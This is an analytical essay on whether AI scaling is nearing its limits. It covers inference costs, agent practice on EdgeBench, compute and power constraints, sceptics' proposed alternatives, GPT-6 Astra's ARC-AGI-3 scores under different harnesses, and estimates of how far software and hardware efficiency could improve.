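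A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, but it pays for inference compute each time. Ord argues that if recent progress comes mostly from longer reasoning, the best abilities will remain expensive to use, and companies will deploy them less widely than they could deploy gains from pretraining.

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of any particular ability falls quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% in December 2024 at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, almost 390 times less. This fall is not typical, because developers had focused heavily on the benchmark. If the cost falls fivefold a year, which is more usual, an ability that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in just under three years.

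Epoch AI and Ord can both be right, because they are describing different costs. Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed ability over time, while Ord is mostly concerned with the cost of the newest ability at each date. High costs will be temporary for a company that only needs last year's performance, but a company that always needs the strongest model may keep paying them, because developers use the savings from cheaper reasoning to let the next model reason for longer. This matters most for forecasts in which frontier models do large amounts of research, since those models would be expensive to run.

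### Practice on a single task

The longest runs give models time to try something, see the result and adjust. *EdgeBench* (2026), a paper from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, measures how much this helps. Its 134 tasks range from repairing large programs to proving theorems and playing games, and take human experts an average of 57 hours. AI agents, models that can act through software tools, worked on each task for 12 hours. They could run their own tests and submit work to a hidden grader, which returned scores or comments. The measurements cover about 38,000 hours of work.

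| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The second doubling of time raised each model's score by less than the first did, or by about the same amount. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when its time went from two hours to four, and another 4.1 when it went from four to eight. GPT-5.5 scored higher after four hours than GPT-5.4 did after twelve, so switching to the newer model helped more than tripling the older one's time.

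The ByteDance team fitted the average scores with the same kind of curve that Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, but with hours of work in place of training compute:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β is the steepness. The team derives the curve by modelling a task as a network of partial results, where each result the agent finds makes neighbouring ones easier to find. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and it slows again later because little remains to be found. The rate of progress with respect to the logarithm of time is proportional to x × (1 − x), where x is the share of results already found.

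The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.998, and a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the run to within one point. The curve is therefore useful for forecasting, but its close fit is weak support for the theory. The researchers plotted each agent's best score so far, which can only rise, and averaged it over many tasks, which smooths out the jumps. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with a typical error of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the researchers' curve. A straight line against the logarithm of time fitted clearly worse, with an error of 0.72, so the slowing within a run is real. The researchers caution that the ceiling applies to the period they measured and may not be an absolute limit.

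More time helps an agent build on what it has already found, beyond giving it more chances to be lucky. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six fresh two-hour runs, and kept the best result from the six. On 17 tasks, the continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. In a task to reconstruct the first detection of gravitational waves, a GPT-5.5 agent submitted 224 versions. Only 27 of them noticeably improved its best score, but that score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 because the agent kept each improvement and then worked on the largest remaining error.

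These gains depend partly on how much of its work the model can keep in context. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve, with a million tokens of context than with 200,000. Both versions could also save notes to files, so the notes did not fully make up for the shorter context.

The best-known claim from *EdgeBench* is that learning speed doubles about every three months. The paper compared successive models on 18 tasks where first attempts scored about the same, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. That improvement grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The doubling is therefore across successive models. Chen's newspaper account instead attributes it to agents interacting with their environments for long periods, but individual agents slow down as they practise. The doubling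 also can't last long on this scale, since no agent can gain more than the points available.

ByteDance chose tasks with detailed feedback and room for improvement, and left out tasks that depend mainly on vision. The results therefore apply best to work where an agent can check its progress, which is also where reinforcement learning works best. In many jobs, there is much less feedback, or it comes weeks later.

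### Chips, power and money

Falling returns need not slow progress if compute grows fast enough, and so far compute has grown very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, installed AI computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips have more and faster memory and exchange data more quickly. Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

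The growth of inference capacity will probably slow. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), much of the growth came from one change of hardware generation. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, but that the next chip, the VR200, will do only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300. These figures are theoretical, and in a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half its calculated speed.

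Power and money could limit progress sooner than chip design does. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the total power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about New York State's peak demand. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on the same index, reports global AI investment of nearly $582 billion in 2025. Local opposition is also growing. Constantin's *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

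*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip supply as the tightest limits. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need about 800 trillion tokens, well above the central estimate for human text. Developers who reached that scale would have to train on images, video and generated text, or use much of the compute for reinforcement learning.

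### The AI100 panel's claim

The strongest recent statement that scaling is nearing its limits comes from AI100, a Stanford University study in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel for the 2026 report, published in November. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's conclusions that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints", which are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

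According to Constantin, the panel's reasons are a shortage of new high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. The panel expects further gains to come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models, and longer reasoning. This is a narrower claim than the headline that scaling is nearing its limits, because the panel describes pressure on one set of inputs and a shift to another, and using more compute on each answer is itself a kind of scaling. The panel also writes that if the present pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

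Stanford's annual AI Index, from the same institute as AI100, seems to contradict the panel. Banyan Hill quotes its 2026 edition as concluding that AI capability "is not plateauing". The index records that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, rose from 8.8% to more than 38% in about a year. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. The SWE-bench figure is somewhat suspect because about a sixth of the benchmark's problems have tests that reject some correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

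Stanford's AI Index records how much models improved, while AI100 addresses what future improvements will cost. Scores can rise quickly even as each further gain becomes more expensive, as long as spending grows faster than the cost. AI100 also warns that AI "is not yet paying its way", which matters for scaling because investors may stop funding it while it still produces gains.

Results from everyday work support the panel's caution more than benchmarks do. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and employees may have begun handing over harder tasks. But the slower growth fits the pattern in reinforcement learning and *EdgeBench*, where added compute brings the largest gains on tasks with clear feedback.

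## Whether a different method is needed

More compute still improves language models, especially on tasks with clear feedback. Several prominent researchers accept this but doubt that the approach can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can. They disagree about what is missing.

### What the sceptics think is missing

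Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks developers train models to predict the wrong thing, because a model that predicts every word or pixel spends effort on details that nobody could foresee. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of what comes next. An agent with such a world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of video and then less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots that used it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings with success rates of 65 to 80%. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop the idea.

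Language models may also form world models without anyone designing them to. In 2022, researchers trained a small one on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board. But a later model that gave driving directions in New York with nearly 100% accuracy had an internal map full of impossible streets. When researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

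Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn what people would say but get no feedback from the world on whether it was right. He wants agents that pursue goals and keep learning from the results of their actions for as long as they run. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and he sees training on human text as partly another way of building in that knowledge. The best evidence for his view is AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. David Silver, who led that work, has raised over $1 billion for a company that follows the same approach. But most human work lacks the exact rules and clear winners that games have.

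Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks computers are now so large that progress depends on research again. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who masters competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, but who will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. He has not explained in detail what he would build instead.

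Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at applying abstract rules. He proposes combining them with symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit facts and rules. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), for example, a language model suggests points or lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program deduces what follows. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier system solved 10.

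In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus cites a remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that there is probably another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs. The title overstates this remark. One of Marcus's readers, who watched the whole interview, noted that Altman did not say AGI requires a new architecture.

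François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can produce skill in almost anything. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his proposal to combine deep learning, for fast pattern recognition, with symbolic reasoning that builds a custom solution to each new problem.

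### Learning from fewer examples

Much of the sceptics' case depends on how many more examples models need than people do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training models on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, roughly 450,000 times as many.

The comparison changes if it includes what children see. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had taken in about 50 times as much data, in bytes, as the text used to train the largest language models. By that measure, children take in more data than the models do, so they are not necessarily more efficient learners. But much of what they see is repetitive, so counting bytes probably exaggerates how much they have to learn from.

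Driving shows a similar gap. A writer for Transformer points out that Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, a learner would cover 1,500 miles in that time, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's total. But the learner has already spent many years seeing and moving, and Waymo has to handle rare dangers that a driving test never covers.

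In narrow settings, researchers have already closed much of the gap. EfficientZero (2021) learned a world model of each Atari video game and used it to plan. After the equivalent of two hours of play, its median score across 26 games was 109% of a human tester's. It used about 500 times less data than an earlier system that reached a similar level. Nobody has shown a comparable reduction in data for a model with the general knowledge of a language model.

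### Learning after release

Developers normally fix a model's parameters before they release it, so the model does not improve with experience as an employee does. Developers could keep training it, but this tends to erase what it already knows. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this loss in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). When they taught a model new facts by adjusting all its parameters, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89%. When they used a common method that trains only a small number of added parameters, the score fell by 71%. Their new method stores knowledge in many small memory slots and updates only the slots most relevant to the new facts. The model learned as much with this method, and its score fell by only 11%.

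In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model read a passage, write out its implications and then train on them. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without the text, rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. But after repeated updates, it did worse on passages it had learned earlier. These experiments make continual learning in neural networks look difficult to engineer but not impossible, although they cover far less learning than a year in a job involves.

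A model can also learn without changing its parameters by keeping notes, which helps explain why uninterrupted runs beat fresh starts in *EdgeBench*. In a test by the software company Agno, described in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a small model scored 37% alone and 96% with notes from a stronger one. Agno sells this kind of software, and notes about the same public set may work more like a guide to the answers than like general learning. Notes can also preserve mistakes, so in *Continual Harness* Karten has an agent rate each memory from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule it has confirmed repeatedly.

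### ARC-AGI as a test of a predicted limit

Chollet designed his tests around an ability he thought language models lacked. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has the same format but harder rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and each task in the second was solved by at least two ordinary testers.

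Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 at first, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 preview scored 75.7%, and 88% with 172 times as much compute. ARC-AGI-2 was harder for models at first, and the released version of o3 scored about 3% on it in 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both versions, as Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has only 7 million parameters and revises its answer repeatedly. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of several large language models of the time. This supports the view that other designs can learn far more efficiently, but the model can only solve the kind of puzzle it trained on.

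ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions the model and a human need on each level:

level score = (human actions / model actions)^2

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring formula, which squares the ratio of the human's actions to the model's. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs 1.26 times as many scores 63%. The score for a level cannot exceed 100%, and later levels count for more. Squaring the ratio makes improvement look sudden, because a model can become several times more efficient and still score close to zero.

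ARC Prize says, "Humans can solve 100% of the environments", but this does not mean that each person solves all of them. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
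| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by two early models. The models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole, and they sometimes stuck with a wrong idea. Astra was less prone to these mistakes.

In February 2026, Chollet forecast that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. After Astra's release, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

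### Astra's two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same hidden games with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories.

OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both behaviors, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

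Some press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but these scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", well above its best score with the Standard harness.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' criticism that rival developers cannot use the harness behind the higher score, 99.9%. This makes the score a poor basis for ranking models from different companies, but it does not mean that the harness solved the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet distinguishes harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, which he considers unfair, from general settings that any customer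 can use. Built-in knowledge can greatly raise scores without producing a general ability. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Memory explains the gap between Astra's two scores better than hidden help does, because the adapter supplies no rules or strategies. But memory alone does not explain Astra's lead, since Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games after OpenAI restored its memory. The scores alone cannot rule out that some of the improvement came from training on similar games.

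The most important result for the sceptics is how few actions Astra needed. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison counts only actions in the game, so it excludes Astra's enormous prior training.

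Astra also remained expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted. The benchmark has only 110 non-public games, so even if the run covered all of them, Astra cost about $170 per game, more than 13 times as much as a person.

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in frontier capabilities but did not claim it was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The result disproves a specific prediction about efficient learning in unfamiliar games, but the games do not test whether a model can remember what it learns for months or choose worthwhile goals for itself.

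### If a new paradigm is needed, how long might it take?

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AGI could arrive soon even if language models cannot reach it. The landmarks he lists include modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. To estimate when the next might come, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

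If t is the time since the last comparable discovery and nothing else is known about how often such discoveries occur, the chance of another within x years is:

P = x / (t + x)

At x = t, this gives 50%, and at x = t/3 it gives 25%. The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, it gives 25% within about five years. These match Alexander's figures, and the same formula gives other answers for other starting points:

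| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The answer depends mainly on how different the next method has to be. Alexander thinks a return to the bottom row is unlikely, because the human brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. His argument is plausible, but it is based on a view about the brain, not on Lindy's law.

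If the next paradigm must be as large a change as the transformer, it still has a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years. Alexander's own list includes a 43-year wait, from 1967 to 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1976 would have put the chance of another advance by 2003 at 75%, but the next one on the list came in 2010.

An advance of the right size may also fail to supply what is missing. If AGI needs two transformer-sized discoveries, the formula gives about a 6% chance that both arrive within three years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimates a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

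Alexander considers Lindy's law an upper bound on the wait, because there are now far more researchers and AI may soon help them. He also argues that laboratories already have the compute to scale up a new method quickly. This seems right for a method that learns from the same text, but less so for world models. The head of Odyssey, which develops them, compares today's versions to GPT-2. Improving them will require a lot of first-person video, which is much harder to obtain than text.

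The argument therefore shows that needing a new paradigm does not prove AGI is distant, but it is much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. Alexander's claim that progress will continue at the same rate after a change of method requires a suitable replacement to be ready, and Lindy's law cannot show that one will be.

### Whether reasoning models count as a new method

How well the sceptics' predictions have held up depends partly on how one classifies reasoning models. In 2024, Chollet doubted that scaling language models alone would solve ARC, as *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* recounts. When o3 did well on it that December, he said the model had an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

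If he meant that larger pretraining runs alone would not be enough, the evidence supports him. GPT-4.5, which was much larger than GPT-4o but had no reasoning training, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, and reasoning models improved much faster.

But reasoning training was a smaller change than many sceptics had said was necessary. Developers added it to an ordinary pretrained transformer without having to replace it. Anyone who expected that solving ARC would require a different architecture, or take decades, was wrong.

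Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI built it with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This suggests that scale still mattered, but OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without experiments that vary one at a time.

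Astra also did some of what LeCun and Marcus say is missing. During the games, it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of objects and rules and used them to plan. With access to a programming environment, it wrote a maze solver and separate programs for combat and moving guards. Marcus could reasonably count this as evidence that symbols help, but a trained language model created the symbols itself, which weakens the case for designing a hybrid from the start. The result also shows that a language model can build a useful world model of a small, predictable game, but not that it could do the same for a kitchen or a hospital.

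The evidence only partly supports Sutton's position. Reinforcement learning has become central to frontier models, as he would have expected, but developers apply it to models already trained on human text, which he considers a poor foundation. No system that learned entirely from its own experience has comparable general ability.

If sceptics call every success a new method and optimists call every new method scaling, no result can count against either side. A fair test has to name the task and the permitted changes in advance. A test of continual learning could require a transformer to work in the same job for a year, remember what it learned and need less help at the end than at the beginning.

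## How far the limits of efficiency may lie

Trends in today's methods cannot show how good the best possible methods would be, so researchers compare AI training with human learning, then guess how far better methods could surpass the brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, uses this approach to estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Software here means everything except hardware, including data, training algorithms and better ways of using inference compute.

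### How the estimate works

If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP each second, 30 years of life (about 10^9 seconds) take 10^24 FLOP. Forethought wrote its note before GPT-6 existed, so it estimated GPT-6's training run at 10^29 FLOP by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in the brain, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, which leaves room for efficiency to improve by 5 orders of magnitude.

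The brain is probably not the most efficient learner possible. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, far less than the 10^29 Forethought assumed. No public estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, but GPT-6 Astra almost certainly used much less than 10^29 too. OpenAI's roughly 100,000 GPUs would take about three years to perform 10^29 operations even if each ran at 10^16 per second, around the theoretical peak of the best current chips.

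The table repeats the calculation for four training runs. The estimate for GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume a run of 10^28 FLOP for a future AI system that could replace every researcher at an AI company.

| Training run | FLOP | Orders above a human lifetime | Total room | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
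| GPT-4 (estimated) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 | 5.3–11.3 | 8.3 |
| Grok 4 (estimated) | 5 × 10^26 | 2.7 | 6.7–12.7 | 9.7 |
| Automated researcher (assumed) | 10^28 | 4 | 8–14 | 11 |
| GPT-6 (assumed) | 10^29 | 5 | 9–15 | 12 |

Replacing the imagined GPT-6 with Grok 4 lowers the total by a factor of 200, from 12 orders of magnitude to 9.7. The room for improvement seems to grow with the size of the training run because the method assumes that every model is as useful as a brain per operation, so a bigger run looks more wasteful. If Grok 4 is less able than a person, the true gap is larger than 2.7 orders of magnitude.

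*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes language models as very roughly 100,000 times less efficient at learning than people. The ratio for Grok 4 is about 500 when only training compute is counted. Getting to 100,000 requires either a much larger training run or adjusting for what models still do worse than people.

### Going beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden reached the additional 4 to 10 orders by estimating the possible gain from each of seven sources:

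| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a network as large as the brain | 10–100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3–10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3–30 |
| Faster communication within teams | 3–10 |

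The factors multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden considered the high end extreme and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they lowered it to 10. Most of the ranges are plausible guesses. For example, the brain can use only nearby signals to adjust a connection, while a training program can use an error at the output to adjust every parameter in the network. This is a real advantage, but nobody has measured whether it is worth a factor of 3 or 100.

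The largest factor comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) as parameters and assume that it takes in one data point per second, or 10^9 in 30 years. At the law's ratio of 20 data points per parameter, a network of that size should be trained on 2 × 10^15 data points. By their calculation, a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute.

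This use of the scaling law gives an absurd result. With the corrected constants, a network with 10^14 parameters trained on 10^9 tokens has the same loss as one with about 290 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. The smaller network is roughly a fifth the size of GPT-2, which could not do what an adult can. Either the law does not apply to brains, or a second of experience contains far more than one token's worth of data. If a second counts as a thousand data points, the same formula gives a gain of only about 50-fold.

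Without this factor, the other six would still give 3 to 9 orders of magnitude, before allowing for overlap between them. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on the scaling law alone, but the rest of it is almost entirely judgement.

### More capability or less compute

The 12 orders of magnitude are Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. They think the compute needed to match today's models could fall by much less than a factor of a trillion, because any useful system needs some minimum amount of computation.

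A simple calculation supports them. The midpoint of their additional range is 10^17 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude below the computation in a human lifetime. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain performs that much in 100 seconds. It is hard to believe that any system could learn an expert's skills from scratch with so little computation.

Past algorithmic progress consists of reductions in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. We can therefore infer little from it about a limit on capability, or from such a limit about how far the compute needed for today's abilities can fall.

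*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a much lower limit of 5 orders of magnitude above the algorithms of 2025 and calls the figure "highly speculative". One argument for it is that algorithms had improved by about 4 orders since 2014, and the researchers thought another 4 more likely than not. They also considered a comparison with the brain, which suggested a gap of about 12 orders, and a rough calculation of the fewest parameters and data points that training might need. The limits in *GATE* and Forethought's note differ by a factor of ten million, mostly because the two groups relied on different rough arguments.

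### How much the brain computes

The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, compared four estimation methods and concluded that this much computation is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance.

One method estimates the brain's computation by counting signals between neurons. If each of 10^14 synapses passes one signal a second and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce its effect, the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. But the average signalling rate is uncertain, and reproducing a signal's effect might take one operation or a hundred, so the method gives a range of about 10^13 to 10^17. A human lifetime could then take from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training would exceed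 the low end by 4.7 orders of magnitude and the high end by 0.7.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough with the right software, which nobody has written. A more efficient program might do the same work with less computation.

*More than MACs* (2025) compares energy use instead of counting the brain's operations. It includes the whole body's power use, about 100 watts, because the body helps gather what the brain learns from. Over 25 years, that is about 22 megawatt-hours, which the paper equates to the energy used to train a model with 10 billion parameters. This measure is less affected by uncertainty about neurons, but it combines the efficiency of the learning method with that of the hardware, so a better chip would narrow the gap even if algorithms did not improve.

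### Whether evolution counts as training

Evolution shaped the structure of a child's brain and the way it learns over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model starts with random parameters. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated the total computation of evolution at around 10^41 FLOP. If this counts as part of human training, Grok 4 took about 14 orders of magnitude less computation to train than a person, and the comparison with the brain no longer shows any inefficiency in the model.

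The usual reason to leave evolution out is that it resembles research more than training. Evolution produced a learning algorithm that each person uses. AI researchers likewise spend years finding a training method, and nobody counts their experiments in the compute used for one training run. The size of the genome supports this view. Davidson and Houlden put it at about 10^9 bits, far too few to specify 10^14 synapses one by one, so a person must learn most detailed knowledge after birth. But a short set of instructions can still be very valuable if it determines what a child notices and how quickly the child learns.

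It seems right to leave evolution out when estimating the limit, because an efficient learner exists regardless of the resources it took to produce. But the example of evolution doesn't show that finding such a learner will take few resources.

### Whether people and models learn comparable things

Grok 4's training used about as much computation as 500 human lifetimes. If the model had learned the equivalent of 500 people's expertise, the first step of Forethought's calculation would leave no gap. Language models know far more facts, languages and fields than any one person. But they are much worse than people at retaining what they learn on the job, and they learn little from text about handling physical objects.

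A fair comparison requires equal ability, but estimates that adjust for ability vary enormously. According to *GATE*, Davidson estimated in 2023 that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude more than a human brain uses in a lifetime. Adding the 4 to 10 orders beyond the brain would give a total of 16 to 22. The assumption about ability can therefore change the answer more than the choice between Grok 4 and an imagined GPT-6.

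The brain is good evidence that more efficient general learning is physically possible, but it cannot establish how large the improvement could be, even to within a few orders of magnitude.

### The limits of hardware

Better chips could raise effective compute further. Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer must release as heat to erase one bit. At room temperature, it allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that each 8-bit operation takes about ten erasures, which would put the limit at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so efficiency could improve by roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude.

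Only about 2 of those orders of magnitude seem available with the current kind of chip technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might in principle go past Landauer's limit. Forethought counts growth from building more chips separately. The hardware limit is more certain than the software limit because it comes from physics, but it applies only to the energy per operation, not to how many operations a given ability requires.

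### What learning theory can bound

Mathematics does set a limit on how well a model can predict text. If p is the true distribution of the data and q is the model's prediction, then:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the data. KL(p‖q) is the additional loss that arises when the model's predictions differ from the true probabilities. It can't be negative, so no algorithm can push the expected loss below H(p). H(p) is the irreducible loss in the scaling law, although researchers know its value only from fitted curves.

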